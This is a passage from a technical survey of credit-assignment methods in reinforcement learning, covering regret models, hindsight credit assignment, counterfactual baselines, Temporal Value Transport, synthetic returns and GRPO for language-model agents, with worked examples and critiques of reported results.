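Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a car near a wall. In the first, the car starts in safety and ends just before an unavoidable crash. In the second, it starts in danger and escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −1. The first clip's total reward is 0, because the crash hasn't happened yet, and the second's is −1. The standard model therefore predicts that people will choose the first clip 73% of the time. The first clip's regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100, whereas the second's is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0. The regret model therefore predicts that people will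 almost always choose the second clip, as most people would probably expect.

When chance affects the result, Knox and colleagues replace the formula with the sum of $-A^*(s_t,a_t)$, the negated advantages of the actions under the best policy, which measures the quality of the decisions rather than luck. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win earns a large reward, but it still has positive regret if buying tickets loses money on average. People may not always judge this way, and Knox and colleagues suspect that instructions or the design of the labelling interface can lead them to judge either decisions or results.

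Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons generated by the regret model identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The model that adds up rewards lacks this guarantee in several cases, including when segments contain only one step. These proofs assume that people follow each model exactly. They also collected human comparisons in a simple grid world, where the regret model predicted people's choices better and tended to lead to better policies.

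Regret may also explain some of the disagreements between people and scripts. A judge who rejects an ant walking away from its goal may be thinking about where it will end up, and explaining that judgment requires neither a history-dependent reward nor unequal weights. Kim and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, but note that the regret method relies on several further assumptions. Regret is also harder to compute, because the values $V^*$ depend on the reward function being learned.

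The regret model is especially relevant to late outcomes because $V^*(s_H)$ includes what happens after the clip ends. None of the tutor's lessons earns any marks on the day, so a model that adds up the true rewards treats every pair of lessons as a tie. An experienced colleague could still compare two lessons the same evening and prefer the one that left the pupil better prepared for the exam. But the colleague must know which lessons lead to good marks. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely when people have less expertise. If nobody yet knows what improves an outcome sixty days away, early comparisons can only reflect the judges' guesses.

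## Hindsight credit assignment: asking which actions made the outcome likelier

A value function estimates the return an action is likely to bring. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) introduces HCA, a method that works backward from an observed outcome. HCA trains a classifier to estimate the probability that the agent took a particular action earlier, given that outcome. If this probability is higher than the probability the policy assigned to the action, the action made the outcome likelier.

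### The hindsight distribution

Suppose a tutor picks 100 of her 1,000 pupils at random and gives them a diagnostic test. Of the 40 pupils who later earn a distinction, 20 took the test. Under her policy, each pupil had a 0.1 probability of getting the test, but among pupils with a distinction the share who took it is 0.5. This share corresponds to the hindsight distribution $h(a \mid s, z)$, which gives the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given the outcome $z$ that followed.

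Bayes' rule connects it to the policy:

$$h(a \mid s,z) = \frac{P(z \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{P(z \mid s)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{h(a \mid s,z)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(z \mid s,a)}{P(z \mid s)}$$

The right-hand ratio shows how many times likelier the outcome becomes when the agent takes the action. In the example, 20% of tested pupils earn a distinction, against 4% of all pupils, and both ratios equal 5. Harutyunyan and colleagues convert this into a credit factor:

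$$c = 1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s,z)}$$

For the test, the factor is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8. Skipping the test has a policy probability of 0.9 and a hindsight probability of 0.5, so its factor is 1 − 0.9/0.5 = −0.8.

When the two probabilities are equal, the factor is zero. Suppose the tutor also marks homework in red or green ink at random, which has no effect on the exam. About half of the pupils with a distinction will have had red ink, so the ink gets no credit. An ordinary policy-gradient method instead makes actions more likely when the return is above its average. If a distinction counts as 1 and anything else as 0, this method credits the ink with 0.96 after every distinction and −0.04 after every other result, and it needs many pupils for these to cancel out.

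### Conditioning on returns or on states

The outcome $z$ can be the whole return. The advantage of an action is then an average over the episodes in which the agent took it:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \mid s,a}\Big[\Big(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s,G)}\Big)\,G\Big]$$

A fifth of the tested pupils earn a distinction, so the advantage of the test is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Subtracting the overall success rate (0.04) from the success rate with the test (0.20) also gives 0.16.

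HCA can also credit each reward separately, using the state in which it arrived. Let $s_k$ be the state $k$ steps after the action and $R_k$ the reward received there. Then

$$A^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) - r^\pi(s) + \mathbb{E}_{\tau \mid s}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 1}\Big(\frac{h(a \mid s,s_k)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1\Big)\gamma^k R_k\Big]$$

where $r^\pi(s)$ is the policy's average immediate reward. This average runs over all episodes from state $s$, including those in which the agent did something else. Each distinction adds 5 − 1 = 4 to the case for the test and 0.5/0.9 − 1 = −0.44 to the case for skipping it, whichever the pupil had. With 4% of pupils earning a distinction, the advantage of the test is again 0.04 × 4 = 0.16. Rewards in states that the action did not affect have a ratio of 1 and drop out of the sum.

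Reversing the question adds no information, so if the tutor estimates the hindsight probability by counting the same 1,000 pupils, the return formula gives the same result as directly comparing success rates, including any errors. The classifier saves data only if it can generalise from one situation to others or if the states let it discard irrelevant rewards. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that such a classifier should be easier to learn than a model of the environment, because it only has to choose among a few actions instead of predicting entire future states.

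### Three small tasks

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on three small tasks. They learned the hindsight distribution alongside the policy and averaged the results over 100 runs. They compared HCA with actor-critic, a policy-gradient method that also learns a value function.

In Shortcut, the agent moves along a short chain of states, and from each one it can jump to the goal or step to the next state. Every step gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives +1. On a chain of length five, state-conditional HCA switched to the shortcut faster than the baseline. The researchers also fixed the policy and estimated the shortcut's advantage from 1,000 episodes. When the policy rarely took the shortcut, the baseline had few examples of it to learn from, while HCA could also use episodes that reached the goal by the long route.

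The two versions perform differently on the Delayed Effect task. The agent's first choice determines whether it ends in a state with a reward or one with a penalty. The states in between look the same after either choice, and their rewards are pure noise. State conditioning handles this well because the hindsight probability of the first action, given any of these middle states, equals its probability under the policy. The noise therefore gets a weight of zero, and only the final reward counts.

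Return conditioning did no better than the baseline in this task. The return mixes the one informative reward with all the noise, so the classifier has to learn the distribution of the noise before it can recognise the action. The tutor has the same difficulty if her opening test adds 1 mark and other influences give the marks a standard deviation of 10. If half the pupils take the test, about 52.5% of those who score 10 marks above average will have taken it. Separating 52.5% from 50% by two standard errors requires 1,600 pupils with roughly that mark. The classifier has to detect the same small effect as a direct comparison of averages.

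State-conditional HCA also learned Delayed Effect when it stopped at a middle state and used that state's estimated value in place of the final reward. It succeeded because its classifier was imperfect; with a perfect classifier, the middle state would be uninformative. Harutyunyan and colleagues explain that the classifier learns faster than the policy and so briefly overestimates the probability of the more common action. If that is the bad action, the middle state's value is negative, and the overestimate happens to push the policy toward the good action.

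In Ambiguous Bandit, the agent chooses once between two actions. Each action usually leads to its own state but sometimes to the other's, and the states pay noisy rewards that average 1 and 2. Both versions of HCA beat the baseline when the agent could see which state it had reached. When the researchers hid the state, state conditioning failed because the agent saw the same thing after either action, so the hindsight probability always equalled the policy's. Return conditioning still worked, since a high reward remained evidence for the better action. But it requires sorting returns into bins, and Harutyunyan and colleagues found it sensitive to the number of bins.

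### Atari games and a short reach

Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, implemented state-conditional HCA with neural networks and found that it barely made progress on Atari games. The policy could not improve until the classifier had learned something useful, and a poor classifier gave credit to the wrong actions. Negative returns caused a worse failure. If the classifier's guess does not yet depend on the outcome, negative returns push the policy away from that guess until the policy puts all its probability on one action.

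They made three changes. The first builds the policy into the classifier:

$$h(a \mid s,s') \propto \pi(a \mid s)\,e^{g(a,s,s')}$$

The network learns only the correction $g$, so before training the hindsight probability is close to the policy's and actions receive almost no credit. The second change adds potential-based shaping, with the learned value function as the potential, so that rewards average about zero and long runs of negative returns become less likely. The third change, used in some versions, caps the hindsight probability at three times the policy's.

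They compared the result with A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on 32 games with three runs each. With or without the cap, HCA did better than A2C on 10 games, about as well on 8 and worse on 12, and it learned nothing on the remaining 2. One success was Carnival, a shooting gallery with a valuable windmill almost entirely hidden behind a block. The HCA agent learned the precise shots needed to hit the windmill, while the A2C agent used its bullets on easy targets.

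The classifier could identify an action from a state soon afterwards, but its predictions from later states were hardly better than the policy's own probabilities. Alipov and colleagues therefore compared HCA with versions of A2C that ignored everything more than 5, 10, 15 or 20 steps ahead. In StarGunner, the 5-step version did as well as HCA. In BeamRider, HCA beat all four, so it had learned more in that game than to ignore distant events. Even so, the agent learned from 32 steps at a time and could credit an action for anything beyond them only through the value function. Harutyunyan and colleagues had suggested pairing hindsight with Temporal Value Transport, which uses a memory to skip irrelevant stretches of an episode.

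### Separating skill from luck

Noise from the rest of an episode can also be removed by estimating how lucky the agent was. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, keep the ordinary policy gradient but change the baseline that it subtracts from the return. The usual advantage estimate is $G_t - V(s_t)$. Theirs is

$$G_t - V(s_t, \Phi_t)$$

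where $\Phi_t$ is a learned summary of what happened in the episode, including events after the action.

The main test, Key-to-Door, has three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first, collect ten apples in the second, and open a door in the third if it has the key. Opening the door gives a reward of 1. In the high-variance version, the apples in an episode are either all worth 1 or all worth 10, at random. An agent that collects all the apples but ignores the key gets a total reward of 10 or 100, so its baseline in the first room is the average, 55. The summary $\Phi_t$ can record what an apple was worth, which makes the baseline exactly 10 or 100.

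| Estimate | Key and door, apples worth 10 | No key, apples worth 10 | Key and door, apples worth 1 | No key, apples worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | 46 | 45 | −44 | −45 |
| Hindsight baseline | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The ordinary estimates contain the same difference of 1, but the value of the apples swamps it.

The summary must not reveal the action. If $\Phi_t$ recorded that the door had opened, the baseline would rise to 101, the advantage would fall to zero, and the action that opened the door would get no credit. To prevent this, a second network predicts the action from $\Phi_t$, and training penalises the summary when the prediction improves on the policy's probabilities. If the summary is independent of the action, the gradient is unbiased and the variance of the advantage estimate is no higher than with the ordinary baseline, a bound on variance that HCA does not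 guarantee.

In the high-variance rooms, ordinary actor-critic needed about three billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, whereas counterfactual credit assignment (CCA) learned quickly and consistently. Both versions of HCA did worse than CCA and struggled even in the low-variance rooms, which actor-critic solved perfectly. Mesnard and colleagues suggest that HCA relies too heavily on its classifier and performs worse when the classifier is inaccurate.

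A harder test combined up to six tasks in one 140-step episode. In each task, the agent chose between two coloured boxes and found out only later, in another room, whether it had chosen correctly. Two tasks had rewards of 80 and 100, and the other four had rewards between 2 and 10. CCA solved all six within 500 million steps. Actor-critic learned the two high-reward tasks but still failed the other four after two billion steps, and HCA learned almost nothing on those four.

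CCA is also weaker when luck plays little part. In a one-step task with very little noise, its performance fell because some information about the action leaked into the summary, so the agent attributed part of its own effect to chance. The tutor would face the same problem in deciding what to count as luck. The difficulty of this year's exam paper is safe to include because no lesson affects it, but the hours a pupil revised in the final week are not safe to include if the diagnostic test encouraged that revision.

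### An unstable ratio

Return-conditional HCA divides by a learned probability, so small errors in that probability can cause large errors in the credit factor. If the policy takes an action half the time and the action's true hindsight probability is 0.02, the credit factor is −24. Estimating the hindsight probability as 0.01 changes the factor to −49. *HINDSIGHT-DICE* (Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam, 2023) replaces the direct division with a technique from off-policy evaluation, in which a network learns a ratio of two distributions from samples. The paper's method, H-DICE, multiplies the network's output by a predicted probability of the return to obtain $\pi/h$.

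They illustrate the change in a grid where the reward is +20 for a diamond, −100 for a fire and −1 for each step. The agent receives the total only at the end. In one position, the trained policy moves right towards a diamond with probability 0.845 and left into a fire with probability 0.002. The table gives the ratio $\pi/h$ and the resulting credit $(1 - \pi/h)\,G$ for two possible returns.

| Move | Return | Direct ratio | Credit | H-DICE ratio | Credit |
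|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −100 | 0.006 | −99 | 0.139 | −86 |
| Left | 69 | 0.013 | 68 | 0.015 | 68 |
| Right | −100 | 4.019 | 302 | 0.139 | −86 |
| Right | 69 | 1.949 | −65 | 0.014 | 68 |

Velu and colleagues attribute H-DICE's success to ratios that vary less than the direct ones but follow the same trends. However, its credits suggest that steadier updates may matter more to its results than accurate credit. After a return of −100, the direct ratio favours moving right, because that move made the bad result less likely, while H-DICE gives both moves the same negative credit. Its ratio cannot exceed 1 in the default setting, so its credit always has the same sign as the return, and in these four cases that credit is close to the return itself.

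Velu and colleagues delayed all rewards to the end of the episode and compared H-DICE with the policy-gradient method PPO and two versions of HCA that compute the ratio by direct division, one of which clips it to between 0 and 1. H-DICE learned faster and scored higher in two grids, in Lunar Lander with limits of 500 and 1,000 steps, and on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. On Swimmer and Walker, it was about level with PPO and the clipped version of HCA. Its lead in Lunar Lander and HalfCheetah grew when episodes could run longer. Each result averages only three runs, and the comparison did not include RUDDER or the least-squares methods, which also address total rewards delivered at the end of an episode.

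### When the state gives too much away

State-conditional HCA has a different problem, which Alipov and colleagues noticed in BeamRider. Three steps before a shot hit its target, the classifier gave credit to every action that kept the spaceship still. Staying still did not affect the hit, but it made the exact state that followed more likely, because that state included the ship's position. The classifier could not learn that the exploding target mattered rather than the ship's position.

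*Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) showed an extreme case of this. If the tutor's records on the eve of the exam include each pupil's marked homework, the state reveals the colour of the ink. For a pupil with red ink, the hindsight probability of red is then 1 and that of green is 0. With a policy probability of 0.5 for each, the weights are 1/0.5 − 1 = 1 for red and 0/0.5 − 1 = −1 for green, so a distinction counts fully in favour of whichever ink the tutor used.

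REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, credits every action in an episode with the rewards that follow it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that hindsight credit assignment (HCA) becomes identical to REINFORCE when every sequence of actions leads to a different state, apart from a small simplification in how their version handles immediate rewards. HCA then has the same high variance as REINFORCE. Many common tasks come close to this extreme, because an agent needs detailed states to act well, and almost any action changes some detail of a camera image or a robot's joints.

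Their remedy, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), replaces the future state with a rewarding outcome $u$:

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{p(a \mid s,u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1$$

The outcome $u$ can be the reward itself or a learned description of the object that produced it. Given only that a pupil earned a distinction, red ink has a hindsight probability of 0.5, so its weight is again zero. With correct weights, the gradient estimate is unbiased if $u$ contains everything needed to predict the reward. For a single decision followed by a single final reward, Meulemans and colleagues also prove that variance is lowest when $u$ is the reward alone, rises as $u$ includes more about earlier actions, and never exceeds that of REINFORCE.

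A description of the object helps when different objects give the same reward. In the treasure game from the discussion of RUDDER, the agent gets the treasure in 20% of all episodes and 80% of those with the key. With nine apples worth 1 each added to the game, an average episode contains 9.2 rewards of 1, or 9.8 with the key. Conditioning on the reward alone gives the key a weight of only 9.8/9.2 − 1 = 0.065 for each apple and for the treasure. Conditioning on the object gives it a weight of 0.8/0.2 − 1 = 3 for the treasure and zero for the apples. Both sets of weights add up to the correct advantage of 0.6 on average, but a classifier could easily miss a weight of 0.065.

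Meulemans and colleagues checked the theory in randomly generated decision trees using exact weights, whereas an agent has to learn the weights from experience. HCA's variance matched that of REINFORCE when no states overlapped, and fell as more routes led to the same state. In a version of Key-to-Door, COCOA kept performing well as the door was moved further from the key, while HCA and the other baselines deteriorated. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* objects that COCOA and CCA both need a learned model, whereas its own test for small problems only counts how often events occur.

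COCOA's credits mean something different from RUDDER's redistributed rewards. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) rates COCOA against five desirable properties and finds that it gives no credit to actions without a causal effect. But COCOA can also give no credit to actions that do have a causal effect, and its credits need not add up to the return.

### What hindsight needs when outcomes are late

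A trained RUDDER network could credit a lesson the same evening, but a hindsight classifier needs the outcome as an input, so if the tutor's marks arrive after sixty days, the credit has to wait until then. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe a version of the hindsight method that stops early and uses the estimated value of the latest state in place of later rewards, but the accuracy of its credit then depends on that estimate. The outcomes must also vary, because if every pupil passes, a pass gives no information about how the tutor taught. Velu and colleagues note that their classifier needs a range of returns to learn anything meaningful.

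When it makes each decision, the learner also has to record the state, the action and the probability the policy gave that action. The state must include whatever influenced the choice. If the tutor mainly tests keen pupils and does not record keenness, the learner will credit the test for their distinctions even if the test is useless. Hindsight methods for language models have a related limit. Knowing the outcome "does not by itself distinguish luck from causal contribution" (*From Reasoning to Agentic*, 2026).

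The hindsight distribution goes out of date when the policy changes. Suppose the tutor now tests half of her pupils instead of a tenth. If she keeps the old hindsight probability of 0.5, the test's credit factor drops to 1 − 0.5/0.5 = 0, although the test works as well as before. Alipov and colleagues use a form that corrects this. In the old records, a distinction multiplies the odds that a pupil was tested by nine, from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 1. Applying the same multiplier to the new even odds gives 9 to 1, a hindsight probability of 0.9, and the factor becomes 1 − 0.5/0.9 = 0.44. This is smaller than the original 0.8 because distinctions are now more common.

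That correction covers only the decision, but the multiplier of nine also depends on what the tutor does in the following weeks. If she starts using the test results to plan her lessons, the test may become far more valuable than the old marks can show.

Velu and colleagues retrained their classifier and its companion networks after every policy update, then tried retraining them less often on a grid and on HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah, retraining one-fiftieth as often hardly hurt performance and sometimes improved it slightly, perhaps because the networks had more data to learn from. This is encouraging for the tutor, who revises her methods about eight times before a mark arrives. But PPO changes a policy in small steps, and the simulated robot's physics stayed the same throughout, while the tutor may change her methods sharply, and her pupils and exam may change too.

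## Assigning credit by recalling earlier moments

When a diagnostic test from the first day helps the tutor plan a lesson six weeks later, she can credit the test directly, without working back through the lessons in between. Several methods similarly let an agent store its experiences and assign credit for a later event directly to an earlier one. *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of these methods, Temporal Value Transport (TVT).

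### Temporal Value Transport

TVT needs an agent with a searchable memory. At every step, the agent compresses what it sees, its last action and its last reward into a vector and stores it. To search the memory, it produces a key, compares the key with the stored vectors, and reads back a weighted mixture of the best matches. The weights $w[t]$ add up to 1, and a separate number, the read strength, controls how sharply they concentrate on the best matches. The agent learns on its own to retrieve whatever helps it choose actions and predict its future reward.

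When the read strength exceeds a threshold at step $t'$, TVT adds part of the agent's current value estimate to the rewards of the remembered steps:

$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + \alpha\, w_{t'}[t]\, \hat V_{t'+1}$$

The estimate comes from the step after the search because that is when the agent first uses the retrieved information. TVT leaves out steps within $1/(1-\gamma)$ of the search, since ordinary learning already covers them. Suppose the agent in the treasure game stands at the door with a value estimate of 0.8 and puts all its weight on the memory of picking up the key. With $\alpha = 0.9$, picking up the key earns an extra reward of 0.72, however long ago it happened. With ordinary discounting at $\gamma = 0.96$, a reward 450 steps away would shrink to about a hundred-millionth of its size.

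Hung and colleagues tested TVT in simulated rooms that the agent sees in first person. Most tasks follow the three-room pattern of Key-to-Door, in which a distracting phase of collecting apples separates a useful but unrewarded action from the later reward it makes possible. The apple phase lasted 30 seconds, or 450 steps at 15 frames per second. One test extended it to 60 seconds, or 900 steps.

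| Task | What the agent must do before the apples | What it can do afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Visual Match | Find a coloured square in a two-room maze | Pick the matching square from four | Only TVT learned to look for the square |
| Key-to-Door | Pick up a key | Open a door to a reward | Only TVT reliably picked up the key |
| Latent Information Acquisition | Touch three objects to see which are good | Collect only the good ones | TVT usually touched all three, the same agent without TVT about one |

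In Active Visual Match, the total reward from apples had a variance of 630, or a standard deviation of about 25 points. Without TVT, the agent scored only slightly better than a random choice, because it succeeded only when it happened to see the square. Agents could learn despite the delay when the apples added little or no variance. When apples were worth nothing, agents with a discount factor close to 1 solved the task without TVT, and in Key-to-Door even a plain LSTM agent succeeded if the reward from apples varied little. TVT helps by excluding the apple rewards from the learning target, which in the first room of Key-to-Door had almost a hundred times less variance than the full return.

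Key-to-Door also shows that a memory can be useful for learning even if the agent doesn't need it to act. The best action in the last room is to walk to the door, with or without the key. The agent still retrieved its memory of the key because it improved the value estimate, and this retrieval was enough to trigger TVT.

TVT can also transport value in stages. In a longer task with two apple phases, the agent needed a key from the first room to see a coloured square in the third, and had to match that square in the fifth. TVT carried value from the fifth room to the third and from there to the first, and was the only method to solve the task reliably. Each of these results is an average over five training runs.

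### Why transported value is biased

RUDDER moves reward within an episode, whereas TVT adds reward. In the treasure example, a successful episode earns 1 for the treasure and another 0.72 for the key. The total no longer equals the true return, so the guarantee that the best policy stays the same doesn't apply.

TVT also transports a share of the whole value estimate, not just the part that the remembered action caused. Suppose the tutor expects a mark of 60 when she looks up the diagnostic test. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the test receives a bonus of 54 marks, although it adds only 1 mark to the result. This would do little harm if skipping the test received a similar bonus, because only the difference affects her choice. But a tutor who skipped the test has no result to look up, so skipping receives no such bonus. More generally, a memory can help predict an outcome without containing an action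 that improved it.

Hung and colleagues acknowledge that TVT is a heuristic and that it can bias behaviour when rewards follow actions quickly. On a set of ordinary tasks, the agent generally did as well with TVT as without it, but did slightly worse on one task where memory is useful and there are no long delays. They added a small penalty for strong reads to discourage needless transport. TVT also needs some reward to start from, so it never triggered in Montezuma's Revenge, where even the first reward requires a long sequence of correct moves.

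### Synthetic returns

TVT does not learn how much each earlier state contributed to a reward, as Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*. Their method estimates these contributions by regression. At every step, it predicts the current reward from the current state and all earlier states in the episode:

$$r_t \approx b(s_t) + g(s_t)\sum_{k<t} c(s_k)$$

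Here $b$ is the part that the current state explains and $c$ is the contribution of an earlier state. The gate $g$, between 0 and 1, determines whether the past matters at this step. In the treasure game, suppose the agent's view at the door does not show whether it has the key. The network can then predict the treasure by setting $g$ to 1 at the door, $c$ to 1 for picking up the key, and $b$ to 0.

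The number $c(s_t)$ is the synthetic return of a state. The agent receives a weighted sum of it and the real reward:

$$\tilde r_t = \alpha\, c(s_t) + \beta\, r_t$$

Because $c$ depends only on the earlier state, a trained network can reward the agent for the key immediately, before it reaches the door. TVT can assign credit only after the agent retrieves the memory, and only if both moments fall within the same stretch of training data. The tutor could credit a lesson on the day she taught it, as with a trained RUDDER network.

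If the view at the door shows the key, the regression can explain the reward from that view and give earlier states no credit. When several earlier states predict the same reward, the regression does not determine how to divide the credit among them. The gate also relies on the simplifying assumption that each state contributes to only one later state. The method can also count a reward twice, once through $c$ and once through ordinary learning. Raposo and colleagues say this caused no trouble in their tests because a low discount factor kept the real reward from reaching distant actions.

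They added synthetic returns to IMPALA, an actor-critic agent that learns from many simulations in parallel. In their grid version of Key-to-Door, with a 60-step apple phase, the agent with synthetic returns learned to fetch the key consistently, and IMPALA alone did not. In another test, the agent had to catch 20 falling balls and found out only at the end how many it had caught. With synthetic returns, it caught all 20 after 60 million steps, while IMPALA alone averaged 13 after 200 million. The synthetic return rose at each catch, even though the game gave no reward at that point.

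Raposo and colleagues tested synthetic returns on the Atari game Skiing, in which the penalties for missed gates arrive together at the end of the run. The agent's memory had room for 2,000 steps. IMPALA with synthetic returns reached human performance in less than 1.5 billion steps, while IMPALA alone failed to learn. Agent57, which they believe was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to reach human performance on Skiing, needed 43.5 billion steps in its best run. Raposo and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero, so their agent learned only from synthetic returns, not directly from the real penalties.

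This success was not reliable. The published curves show the best four of 40 runs, each with a different random seed and randomly chosen settings. Raposo and colleagues report considerable variation even among runs with similar settings. They stopped the less promising runs early, but if all 40 had lasted 1.5 billion steps, the search would have used 60 billion, more than Agent57's best run. The comparison also leaves out Agent57's other runs, so it shows how fast each method can learn when it works, but not how much computation someone should expect to need.

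### Bookmarking decisions

Two papers from October 2026 use other methods to choose which moments deserve credit. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* marks points where the agent's action changes something. Its main test is a small version of the watch repair problem. The agent sees one of four brands, decides whether to repair the watch, and learns the profit 50 steps later. Its actions in between don't affect the outcome.

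The method counts how often each of the state's five components changes after each action. If a component's rates differ between actions by more than four standard errors, the method treats that component as under the agent's control and records the situation just before the change. It then averages the complete returns for each brand and choice. It found the correct component in all 20 runs and needed an average of 1,532 episodes to reach 95% correct decisions, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER.

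Nineteen of those runs finished in 1,196 to 1,221 episodes, and much of that length comes from the test's settings. The method must try both choices at least 60 times for each brand, which takes at least 480 episodes, and the accuracy measure averages over 750 episodes. Because each episode has only one decision, averaging complete returns is essentially Monte Carlo learning, which the comparison omits. The test shows that counting can locate a single decision in a simple, fully visible state, but not how the method handles several decisions that affect one another.

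The second test uses AppWorld, a benchmark in which a language model completes tasks by calling software tools. Counting changes in separate components is impractical there, so the method bookmarks every turn whose tool call changes the state of the environment. It compares the words in each bookmarked output with those in the episode's last output, and gives the most similar bookmarks more weight in training. A decisive early call can therefore fail to get the extra weight if its output uses different words. TVT's learned searches were more flexible. Hung and colleagues found that the agent solved Key-to-Door just as easily when they changed the key's colour from black to blue.

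At the end of training, the agent with bookmarks completed 22 of 48 attempts and the agent without them completed 17. The difference is about one standard error, and each figure comes from a single training run. Part of the gain may also come from an easier mix of tasks, because the success rates by difficulty imply that the hardest tasks, which neither agent could solve, made up about a twelfth of the batch for the agent with bookmarks and a sixth for the other. The paper does not treat this result as independent confirmation of the method.

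### Following a graph of explanations

A language model can also suggest which earlier events led to an outcome. In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a record of an episode and asked it to identify which earlier events plausibly contributed to each later one and give each a weight between 0 and 1. The answers form a graph, and a program divides each reward among the events that explain it, in proportion to their weights. The program can repeat this for those events, up to a chosen depth.

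Suppose the model attributes the treasure to opening the door, with a weight of 0.6, and to picking up the key, with a weight of 0.2. At a depth of one, the weights are rescaled to sum to one, so the door receives 0.75 of the reward and the key receives 0.25. If the model attributes opening the door to the key alone, then at a depth of two the door's 0.75 moves to the key, which now has the entire reward.

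Keeping the undiscounted total at 1 does not make the redistribution safe. At a depth of two, the whole reward arrives before the agent opens the door, so opening the door earns no credit, even though the treasure depends on it. RUDDER avoids this problem because each of its rewards uses only information available up to that step, whereas in the method of Corcoll and colleagues, the reward for the key depends on what happened afterwards.

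The graph describes how events are connected and doesn't depend on the reward, so researchers can change the value of an outcome and reuse the same graph. The language model can also draw on general knowledge, whereas RUDDER and TVT have to learn every connection from experience. But the causes it proposes are only plausible, and the redistribution doesn't check whether the outcome would have changed without them.

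Corcoll and colleagues ran two tests in games, each with the reward at the end of the episode:

- In Crafter, a survival game, the agent earns points for achievements such as collecting wood and making tools. Episodes had a limit of 150, 300, 500 or 1,000 steps. The explanation method beat PPO and LaRe, which uses a language model to construct features for predicting the return, at every limit. It was close to LaRe at 150 steps and scored about twice as much at 1,000.
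- In WordCraft, the agent combines items to create a target in at most 50 attempts. All methods solved the version that needs two combinations. With three, only the explanation method came close to an agent that received the true connections.

These are substantial gains over PPO, but PPO had no access to comparable information about how the games work. The tests also leave out RUDDER, TVT and synthetic returns.

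The gains on KuaiRand, a dataset of people's reactions to videos, were smaller. Corcoll and colleagues trained a language model on 700 user sessions and tested it on 300. They gave some training examples more weight based on explanations of whether users returned. Compared with weighting all examples equally, the best of six prompts raised the probability of ranking a liked video above a skipped one by about two percentage points. LaRe had a larger effect on the measures of which videos ranked first. A separate simulated test on KuaiRand used an explanation to predict when a bored user would leave and to block the videos that would cause it. The strongest version more than tripled the agent's return, but the test measured the effect of the blocking rule, not of reward redistribution.

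The largest application was a recommendation system at a global streaming service, where effects can appear days later. Corcoll and colleagues rewarded each recommendation for its "reach", the number of later events that the language model connected to it with high confidence, so here too they did not redistribute an outcome. They tested the trained system without live users, by checking how often it would have made the same recommendations as a historical log. It matched 3.75 times as many as the baseline, with a 95% interval from 2.62 to 5.79. It also matched 3.86 times as many recommendations that led to further listening. Most of the apparent gain in listening therefore comes from matching the log more often, since the two ratios are almost the same.

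### Credit across delays in animals and people

In the brain, the direct chemical link between an action and a reward covers only a short delay. Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues (2020), in *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity*, describe a mechanism they had previously discovered in the striatum, a part of the brain involved in learning from rewards. If a burst of dopamine comes within a few seconds after the cells on both sides of a synapse fire, it can enlarge the small outgrowth that receives the signal. This time limit was measured at particular synapses, and the mechanism can't by itself connect a lesson to an exam mark sixty days later.

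Hung and colleagues argue that memory for specific events supports learning across longer delays. They cite studies in which damage to the hippocampus, a region important for such memories, made rats less willing to wait for rewards. In another study, people became more willing to wait for a larger payment when they were reminded of events they had planned for the time it was due. These findings concern how much animals and people value a future reward, not how they work out which past action produced it.

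In a third study, which is closer to credit assignment, people learning a sequence of actions normally mastered the early actions first. When they were distracted, they first mastered the actions nearest the reward. This suggests that attention helps people connect early actions to a late result, although the finding doesn't show what the brain computes.

Hung and colleagues draw the parallel with TVT as an analogy and say they did not intend the algorithm as a model of the brain. None of the evidence they cite shows that recalling an event adds a current estimate of value to it. In their preprint, *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018), they also cite direct dopamine connections to the hippocampus, which show that memory and reward systems interact but not that they transport value. They add that people can sometimes quickly link an outcome to a cause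 long before it, though not always correctly, whereas TVT learns slowly.

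## Language-model agents: dividing one outcome among many steps

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and reinforcement learning can treat every token as an action. A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers one mathematics problem. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* reports that DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition. A model that acts as an agent works in turns, each with some text and usually a call to a tool such as a search engine. The same survey cites a software-repair setup in which agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. For both mathematics problems and agent tasks, the training signal is often a single score at the end.

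### The same credit for every token

The usual training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares the score $R_i$ of each attempt, called a rollout, with the scores of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If two of eight rollouts succeed, every token in those two gets an advantage of +1.73 and every token in the other six gets −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

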